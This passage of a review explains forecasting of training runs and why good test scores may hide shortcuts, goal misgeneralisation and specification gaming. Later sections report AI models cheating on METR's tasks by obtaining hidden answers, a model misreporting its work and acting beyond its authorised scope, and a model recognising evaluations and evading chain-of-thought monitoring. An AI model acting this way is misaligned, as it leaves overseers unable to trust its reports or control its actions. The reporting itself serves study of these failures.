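Forecasts of exact accuracy transferred badly between datasets. A forecaster trained on ResNet-18 runs with CIFAR-10 was wrong by 31 percentage points on average when applied to Fashion-MNIST, about eight times the error of one trained on Fashion-MNIST itself. Much of this error came from the difference in typical accuracy, which was 67 per cent on one dataset and 89 per cent on the other. But when given one run from the better half and one from the worse half, the same forecaster ordered them correctly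 about 92 per cent of the time. Transfer between the two convolutional networks was better still, except that a forecaster moved from ResNet-18 to the plain network on CIFAR-10 ordered such pairs correctly only 72 per cent of the time. Naik and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for that exception.

The study covers only short runs on two image datasets. About half the configurations in its second phase came from near the estimated boundary between success and failure, so the forecasts' error rates would be different in an ordinary search. This sampling may also have placed test configurations very close to ones used for training, which would make forecasting easier. The study used only one seed per configuration, so it can't show how well telemetry would distinguish seeds that succeed from seeds that fail with the same configuration.

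### Extrapolating a curve

In learning-curve extrapolation, an engineer fits a formula to the first part of a run and uses it to predict the result at the end. This requires no data from earlier runs. For example, if a network's error is 50 per cent after one epoch, 35 after two and 27.5 after four, the curve 20 + 30/t fits exactly, where t is the number of epochs. It predicts an error of 21 per cent after 30 epochs. If another run has already reached 18 per cent, the engineer could stop this one.

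Extrapolating a learning curve is risky because many curves can fit the same beginning. In 2015, Tobias Domhan and colleagues combined several curve shapes and stopped a run when it was unlikely to beat the best one so far. Later methods also give a range of possible outcomes. But a curve can't show the effect of something that hasn't happened yet, such as a planned reduction in the learning rate.

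### Successive halving

Engineers who are testing many configurations can simply compare them. Successive halving trains all of them briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. With 16 configurations, it could proceed as follows:

| Round | Configurations | Trained up to epoch | Additional epochs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
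| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |

The whole search takes 48 epochs, compared with 256 for training every configuration to epoch 16. But the search drops a configuration that ranks ninth after the first epoch, even if it would have been the best after the sixteenth.

Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with different numbers of configurations and different initial amounts of training. One group might start with 16 configurations and train each for one epoch, another might start with fewer and train each for four epochs, and the last would train a handful to the end without discarding any. This gives configurations that improve slowly at first a chance to finish, but it takes more computation. Google's Vizier, a tuning service, can use a simpler rule that stops a run if its performance is worse than the median of earlier runs at the same point.

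### Grokking and other slow starters

Grokking is an extreme kind of slow start in which a network fits its training examples early but learns the task much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found it in small networks trained on tables of simple operations, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Accuracy on new cases could stay at chance long after the network had memorised its training examples, then rise to 100 per cent. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the delay can lengthen a run by orders of magnitude.

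This can happen in a network with two weights. The network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the intended answer is x₁. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10. With squared error, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01 per cent per step, w₁ comes within 1 per cent of its correct value in 21 steps, and the training loss is then practically zero. But because x₂ is 0 in the example, w₂ doesn't affect the training loss. Only weight decay reduces w₂, which takes about 46,000 steps to fall from 10 to 0.1. Until then, the network gives poor answers whenever x₂ is not close to zero.

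Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the same sequence occurs in a more general linear model and calculated bounds on the delay. In the two-weight example, ten times as much weight decay cuts the wait to about 4,600 steps. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from tasks where it normally appeared. Their explanation also concerns the size of the weights. A network can fit the training data with weights of many sizes, but it does well on new cases with only some of them.

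Predicting the delay is harder for an ordinary network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses measured speeds of memorising and generalising to predict which models will grok arithmetic modulo a prime number. It predicts a limit on the prime near 168. At the primes 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay with all ten seeds, which is consistent with the prediction.

Most large language models see each piece of text only about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it before generalising. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that this makes grokking hard even to define for them. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless found some evidence of a similar delay. It divided grammar tests by the model's earlier exposure to related text, and in models with 35 to 130 million weights, accuracy rose on one group before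 the other.

An engineer who stopped runs because of poor accuracy on new cases would discard every network that was about to grok, meaning to start generalizing long after it had fit its training data. Waiting doesn't always work either, because a network that will never learn the task can look exactly the same.

### Forecasting language-model runs

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on 682 real runs from many projects. Each forecaster received the first 20 per cent of a run and predicted the rest. Some forecasters were curve-fitting methods, and others were large language models that could also read the run's settings, description and code. A skill score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it was perfect. If repeating the last value gives an error of 0.10 and the forecast has an error of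 0.04, the skill is 0.6.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs published by the wider community | 0.31 | 0.07 |

It is therefore possible to predict smooth loss curves fairly well without knowing what the experiment is about. The community runs were harder to predict, largely because their logs contained fewer and noisier measurements. In a separate test, mostly on loss curves, showing a language model the complete curves of three related runs cut its error by 39 per cent. Giving it tools to run code and search the literature helped little.

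None of the methods reliably predicted failure. Shortly before a run failed, with 2 per cent of its budget still to go before that point, the best language models ranked it as riskier than a healthy run only 73 per cent of the time. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41 per cent of failures. (A simple threshold did better, but they had used the same quantity to define 38 of the 100 failures.)

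These results look much worse than the failure forecasts of Naik and colleagues, but the problems are different. Naik and colleagues could learn from thousands of runs with the same network and data, and they varied hyperparameters that often decide the outcome early. A company training its largest model has few comparable runs, and its failures may start late.

Knowing about a planned change to training can help predict an outcome that the early learning curve doesn't reveal. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model 72 times, and in half of the runs they stopped updating part of the network after the observed period. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the 20 per cent mark picked the eventual winner in only 46 per cent of 36 pairs. Two large language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read a description of the change and were right about all 36. The experiment tested only one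 kind of change in one small model, and the change was harmful in a way that an expert might also have guessed.

### Scaling laws

A company can't watch the first fifth of a run before deciding whether to buy the computers for it. It can train much smaller models instead and extrapolate from their results. The usual formula is a power law:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other four constants determine how quickly the loss approaches E as N and D grow. Engineers choose all five constants so that the formula matches the small runs.

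The fitting is easier to follow with one quantity, the amount of computation. Suppose the loss is 4.0 with one unit of computation, 3.0 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss half as much as the one before, the loss approaches 2.0, and the forecast for a million units is 2.03. But if chance had made the third loss 2.55, the same calculation would forecast 2.20 for a million units. An error of 0.05 in a small run would change the forecast by 0.17.

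Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in practice in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on a model with 268 million. The laws predicted the larger model well, but independent estimates differed widely when extrapolated much further, mainly in the value of E.

They also found that small models need careful tuning. They saw no law with 4 hyperparameter configurations for each size, could not estimate one reliably with 16, and needed 256 to estimate one accurately. An engineer who tries only a few settings may wrongly conclude that the loss is unpredictable.

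Poor forecasts have affected the design of large models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens and used about the same amount of computation. Later researchers traced the disagreement partly to how each team had counted weights and tuned its small models.

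The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, the company said it had predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law to the losses of training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began. The prediction was very close to the final loss. OpenAI did not publish the amount of computation or the size of the model, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

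### From loss to a particular skill

The loss is an average over all the text, so a skill that affects few tokens barely changes it. If one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0005. A forecast of the total loss could be accurate to three decimal places and still not show whether the model will learn arithmetic. Outcomes can also be bimodal across seeds, so two models with nearly the same loss may differ in whether they have learned a skill.

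Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests of language models from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. On one test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text could change which of two training datasets appeared better for a given test. The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of models and tests, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts.

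Other work is more encouraging. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers keep the training method fixed, but notes that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely after further training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that receives more information than the loss or the amount of computation. It still calls it a challenge to forecast performance on particular tests reliably, partly because performance changes with scale so differently from one test to another.

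A loss forecast can help engineers choose between designs even when it can't predict whether a network will learn a particular skill. Two architectures that reach the same loss on the same training data usually have similar abilities, according to research that Lourie and colleagues rely on and partly confirmed. An engineer can so prefer the design that reaches a given loss with less compute. The comparison is unreliable when the training data differ.

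### Carrying hyperparameters to larger models

A scaling law assumes that the large model will have suitable hyperparameters, but trying hundreds of configurations at full size would be far too expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues introduced one solution in 2021, which is to tune a small model and rescale its settings according to width so that they also suit the large one. A unit fed by a layer 32 times as wide adds up 32 times as many inputs, so if every weight moved by the same amount as before in a useful direction, the total would change 32 times as much. With the Adam optimizer, their method therefore divides the learning rate for the hidden layers by 32, so a rate of 0.004 in the small model becomes 0.000125 in the large one.

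Engineers can also find the best value of a setting at several model sizes and extrapolate to a larger one. If the best learning rate is 0.004 for 10 million weights, 0.002 for 100 million and 0.001 for a billion, the pattern suggests 0.0005 for 10 billion. The extrapolation can fail if something new happens at the larger size. AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base had a loss spike during training at a learning rate extrapolated this way.

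Lourie and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to their hyperparameters. The share of randomly chosen configurations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9 per cent with 4 million weights to 28.1 per cent with 134 million. This would make it easier to reuse settings, since an approximate value is more likely to be good enough. But sensitivity fell much less in an older transformer design that places normalisation after each skip connection. Models hundreds of times larger may also develop instabilities that could not have been seen in these experiments.

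### Forecasting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the score usually has a maximum, so a power law that keeps rising is a poor fit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the amount of computation, M is the value of C at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls the steepness of the curve. With R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.6, B = 1 and M = 10,000 GPU-hours, the score is 0.45 after 10,000 GPU-hours and 0.57 after 90,000.

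This curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the model's score on unseen problems over the next 50,000. Three shorter runs with the same recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. The forecasts worked for recipes that stayed stable, so an engineer would still need to know that a new recipe would not collapse.

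Their comparisons also show why it is risky to choose the run that leads early. Runs with smaller batches improved faster at first but ended with lower scores. Allowing the model to write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final score.

Results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggest that a curve fitted to observed scores does not always predict later ones well. The paper compares an S-shaped curve with a line that keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the observed scores well, but the better predictor of later scores varied between runs and tests. The average score over five tests followed a smoother curve than the scores on some individual tests, so a good fit to the average did not show that each test was predictable.

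*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tries to forecast the results of reinforcement learning before it begins. The model's earlier loss predicted its starting reward well but was a weaker predictor of how quickly the reward would then rise.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the model's own outputs. If a token's score is 1 at step 100 and 2 at step 200, the method predicts 4 at step 400. The extrapolated outputs averaged 0.467 on four tests, compared with 0.448 for a model that had gone through the training. The method therefore found a useful direction for improvement but overestimated how well the real run would do.

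These successes are compatible with the low skill scores that Zhao and colleagues reported. Khatri and colleagues averaged many answers to 1,000 fixed problems, which gave a smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues used noisier records from more than 20 projects, where a forecast that repeated the last score was already hard to beat.

### Large runs that disappointed

OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes predicting how often the model would solve programming problems, grouped by difficulty, from the results of models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. Most predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

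Journalists have reported more serious disappointments. In December 2024, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing people close to the project, reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for a model code-named Orion, and that the results had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That May, the newspaper reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve its abilities significantly.

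Neither report gives the loss that the developers had predicted. The runs may have missed that prediction, which would suggest a fault in the runs or the scaling law. Or they may have met it and produced models that were less useful than people expected from their loss, which could happen even if the runs and the scaling law were sound.

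## Why a good score does not show that the intended task was learned

A network can score well on a held-out test and still have learned something other than the intended task, even if the training run met its forecast and passed every check for bugs. The test examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so the score measures how well the network handles more examples of that kind. If two different rules give the same answers on all the test examples, you can't tell from the score which rule the network has learned.

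### Two epidemics with the same beginning

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates underspecification with a standard epidemic model that has only two adjustable numbers. One is β, the number of people an infected person infects per day while almost everyone is still susceptible. The other is D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so the early data determine only this difference.

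Suppose the observed rate is 0.2. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit exactly, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1. But the first pair predicts about 30 per cent of the population infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 1.5 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D. A separate measurement of how long patients stay infectious would help, but more case counts from the same early weeks would not help much.

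The same problem affects models used in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple models that predict pressure in the eye from a person's genes. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so one variant can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. The models did about equally well on British people whose data was not used in training. Their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a model's rank on the first test was only weakly related to its rank on the second (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

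### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

For their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times. They gave all the networks stress tests, each designed to check a particular behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Most used the ordinary test photographs with a distortion added. Another, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

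The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

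If the ResNet-50 scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would typically be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Luck with the test cannot explain the larger gap, because with 50,000 photographs and independent errors it would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points. Jordan's finding that seeds barely affect the quality of an image network therefore applies only to photographs like those used in training.

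The seed mattered much less for changes in brightness and for ObjectNet. The medical results were also mixed. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. For ten networks that classify skin conditions, accuracy varied unusually between runs in only one of the four skin types that D'Amour and colleagues checked (p = 0.03). With four checks, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11 per cent of the time.

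These networks are old, but newer designs can have the same problem. In Zhao and colleagues' small transformers, the random seed could decide which of two grammar rules a model learned. Leading language models cost too much to train many times, so most of the evidence about them comes from observing how a single model behaves when it can score well without doing the task.

### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink, so in skin photographs the ink tends to appear beside cancers. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a network that had learned to recognise skin cancer from such photographs. They photographed the same moles and cancers with and without ink. The network mistook about 16 per cent of the harmless moles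 for cancer when they were unmarked and about 54 per cent when they were marked.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so using it lowers the loss. Every successful run is likely to use it, whatever the seed. In an underspecified task, the network could reach the same loss without the shortcut, and how much it relies on the shortcut depends partly on the seed.

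They found an example of the second kind in language. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, each with a different random seed, then trained each of the five copies in 20 separate runs to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on the ordinary test.

The stress test used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to a person named by profession or to someone else, such as "The engineer told the client that she needed another week to finish the drawings." The meaning shows that "she" is the engineer, so replacing "she" with "he" should not change a model's answer. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much the replacement changed each model's answer, then correlated the changes with the proportion of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored the stereotype would show a correlation near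 0. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so every model had learned the shortcut to some extent, but the extent varied widely with the seed. A model's accuracy on the ordinary test was almost unrelated to how much it relied on the stereotype.

A shortcut is easy to miss because it often gives the right answer. Tran and Aygun (2026), in *WisdomNet*, point out that engineers usually study a network's mistakes and ignore its correct answers. They conjecture that some of those correct answers are lucky, and that this is why networks can fail on new cases very similar to the training data. The pronoun test shows how this could happen, because a model that associates engineers with men will interpret many sentences about male engineers correctly for the wrong reason.

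### Pursuing the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a network to play by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the coin. The computer generated the levels at random, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

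The researchers then moved the coin. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so scores could not have distinguished them, either on those levels or on new ones with the coin in its usual place. When the researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels, the network ignored it much less often.

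The changed test showed that the network was not simply seeking the coin, but did not fully identify what the network had learned instead. "Keep moving right" and "reach the wall at the end" predict the same behaviour on these levels, so telling them apart takes a further test.

### Satisfying the fitness function and not its author

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the training levels were too uniform. In many of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected from evolutionary computing, the score itself was wrong. Peter Krčah, for example, wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first defined fitness as the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and evolution produced very tall creatures that stood still. He then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose above the ground, and evolution produced a long thin pole with a heavy head, which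 toppled over and swung its foot into the air. The fitness scores looked like a great improvement in jumping, and Krčah discovered that the creatures were falling over instead only by watching them.

In another case, Westley Weimer used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. One evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers in the wrong order. The argument for insertion sort rules this out because it also proves that no item is lost. Weimer's tests didn't check for lost items, presumably because nobody expected a sorting program to discard the list.

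Charles Ofria's case is more troubling, because the evolving programs behaved differently during the test. Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to do so faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The population eventually sped up anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, the programs evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and copied themselves faster afterwards.

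Researchers contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often evolution exploits a flawed score. But the cases do show that a researcher who checks only the score and the fitness graph may miss the problem. The programs didn't need to understand the test, because random mutation produced the behaviour and selection kept it.

### Thompson's circuit

Sometimes an evolved solution does what its designer wanted, but nobody knows under what conditions it will keep working. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The circuit had to output a steady high voltage for one tone and a low voltage for the other.

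Thompson used a chip whose connections a computer could rearrange. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a block of 10 by 10 cells, and the computer measured its fitness by running it on the real chip. The circuit had no clock, the regular signal engineers normally use to measure time. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat, so the task looked very difficult with so few cells. After about 5,000 generations with a population of 50, the circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

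To find out how the evolved circuit worked, Thompson fixed its cells at constant values one by one. Fixing many of them made no difference, but a few affected the result even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts. Evolution could use such effects because they influenced fitness, although a conventional designer would treat them as interference. Later work by Thompson and Paul Layzell explained much of the circuit's behaviour, but not all of it.

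The circuit depended on its surroundings. When Thompson loaded it into another part of the same chip, its performance fell, although about a hundred more generations of evolution restored it. It also worked reliably only over a range of about 10 °C, similar to the range during evolution. The circuit had learned to distinguish the tones on that part of that chip at those temperatures. For an engineer who wanted to manufacture thousands of copies, the task would also include working outside those conditions, which the fitness score did not measure.

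### Cheating in a test of ability

Large language models can also find ways to score well without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

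When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In some cases the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
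|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

A model's score can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the five attempts are left out. Only the first figure is below the 50 per cent mark that defines the time horizon. None of the three shows whether the model could have done the five tasks it cheated on honestly.

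METR does not consider any of its three estimates reliable. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research, but it based this on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied. It also believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating in this test may not carry over to other uses. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the report as formal oversight.)

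### More capable and less reliable

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that could complete harder tasks than OpenAI's earlier models. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, for an article that Mint also published as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Jain said the model was better at finishing tasks without help but worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes the second problem as continuing with a task without the user's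 permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing it from giving up too easily. Suppose an agent needs a file that it has no permission to open. A test that counts only completed tasks gives the agent full marks if it finds another way to the file, but no credit if it stops and asks. A developer who selected models by that score alone would favour the behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold this model.

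OpenAI's other tests did detect the problem, which is good evidence that broader evaluation is worthwhile. But the *Journal* article gives no test results, so readers cannot judge how much worse the model was. Detecting the problem also did not explain it, and according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company still planned to investigate the cause.

### Whether broader evaluation solves the problem

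An engineer might reply that all these failures came from tests that were too narrow. Moving the coin, removing the ink and checking for lost items each exposed a fault that the original score did not reveal. Broader tests can also help choose between networks. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks were equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so an engineer could choose the one that does best on pixelated photographs and lose almost no accuracy on ordinary ones.

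A stress test covers only what somebody thought to test. D'Amour and colleagues found that a network's score on one distortion was a poor guide to its score on another, so the network that does best on pixelated photographs may be no better than average on blurred ones. Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. Ten conditions, such as the camera, the lighting and the patient's age group, with four possibilities each, give more than a million combinations. The researchers recommend building tests around the requirements of each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks (quoted in Datanami, 2020), but they also say that covering the ways a model might fail is a major challenge (reported in Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*).

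Researchers may also have gradually adapted their models to a familiar test, a different problem that fresh data can reveal. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Standard networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old test, although their ranking hardly changed. Fresh photographs of the same kind would not distinguish D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, because all 50 would again score about the same. Distinguishing them requires photographs on which the intended rule and the alternatives give different answers. Data from actual use may include such photographs, but only for conditions that have already occurred.

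Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could in principle reveal a shortcut before any test does. In a network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an engineer can tell from the weights whether it uses x₂. For larger networks, common methods highlight the parts of an input that seem to have influenced an answer. If a skin-cancer network's highlights fall on the ink, an engineer has good reason to investigate. However, *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) cites research that criticises such methods as fragile, open to manipulation and misleading, so highlights on the mole itself are weak evidence that the network ignores the ink.

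Experiments that change a network's internal signals, such as the patching tests by Baherwani and colleagues, provide stronger evidence because they test whether a suspected mechanism affects the answer. But the attention heads that mattered in those tests varied from prompt to prompt, so finding the intended mechanism on one prompt doesn't rule out a shortcut on another.

Another way to look for problems in a language model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. With access to this text for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model often reasoned about the test environment. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use, as Ofria's much simpler programs did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's findings that this model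 showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The two models did about equally well on most tests of whether they behaved as intended, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

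## How engineers decide whether to trust a trained model

Even with test results, an engineer has to decide whether to use a trained model. Trusting the model means being confident that its particular weights will do the task, while trusting the procedure means being confident that the same data, code and hyperparameters will produce a good model again. An engineer can trust one without trusting the other, because a procedure that fails with most random seeds may still produce an excellent model, and a usually reliable procedure may produce a bad one.

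### What developers report

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people at start-ups, listed companies, a city government and similar organisations. One was director of engineering at a small pet-care company whose data was mostly videos of dogs. Whenever the company collected more videos, it retrained its model on all of them, and performance could drop unpredictably. Only one of the interviewees' organisations trained several models on the same data and kept the best, and the pet-care company could not afford to do this. It therefore added new kinds of data only when users' needs required it. This kept the product consistent, but any gaps in the data lasted longer. The company also considered a separate model for each breed, so that adding a breed could not harm the results for the others. But this would have meant testing many models,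 and the company expected them to do worse on mixed breeds.

Other interviewees said they worried less about black boxes when they experimented with inputs, documented the results carefully and kept track of versions. One shopping company's model, trained to recommend products that people would click on, began recommending blurred pictures and strange content, so the company examined its outputs more strictly. Much also depended on the possible harm. A manager at the same company didn't mind a black box unless it hurt someone. After long preliminary work, a property company decided that people should go on valuing homes.

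*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews held in 2023 with ten people who used or developed learned systems in fields such as healthcare, recruitment and self-driving cars. One developer of self-driving cars complained that training the same model on the same data several times can give different results. This makes it hard to tell whether a change fixed a bug or the new run was simply luckier. A healthcare developer said that high accuracy alone would not fully convince customers, and that explanations of individual predictions helped.

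In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues asked 31 people who had built models to investigate errors in a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. The participants could see how an error would change if they removed, relabelled or gave more weight to some training examples. Removal made up 38 per cent of their choices, relabelling 23 per cent and adding weight 39 per cent. The choice depended largely on what each person suspected had gone wrong.

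Spinner and colleagues interviewed only three developers. One "occasionally" debugged models systematically. The others mostly relied on trial and error or switched to a different architecture. When the researchers suggested inspecting individual units to help choose a network's size, the developers preferred to follow established practice and their own experience.

These studies show what can trouble engineers, but not how common distrust is. Nguyen and colleagues recruited their interviewees through their own contacts, and only one of the ten complained about differences between runs. Even if the ten had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a complaint rate of anywhere from 0.3 to 44 per cent among all such people.

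In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers, 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals the same year, and about 30 per cent had little or no trust in code written by AI. The two levels of distrust may differ because the questions were worded differently or because different kinds of people chose to answer. Most respondents were judging tools that other companies had trained, so the surveys don't show how much engineers trust models they train themselves.

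### The alchemy dispute

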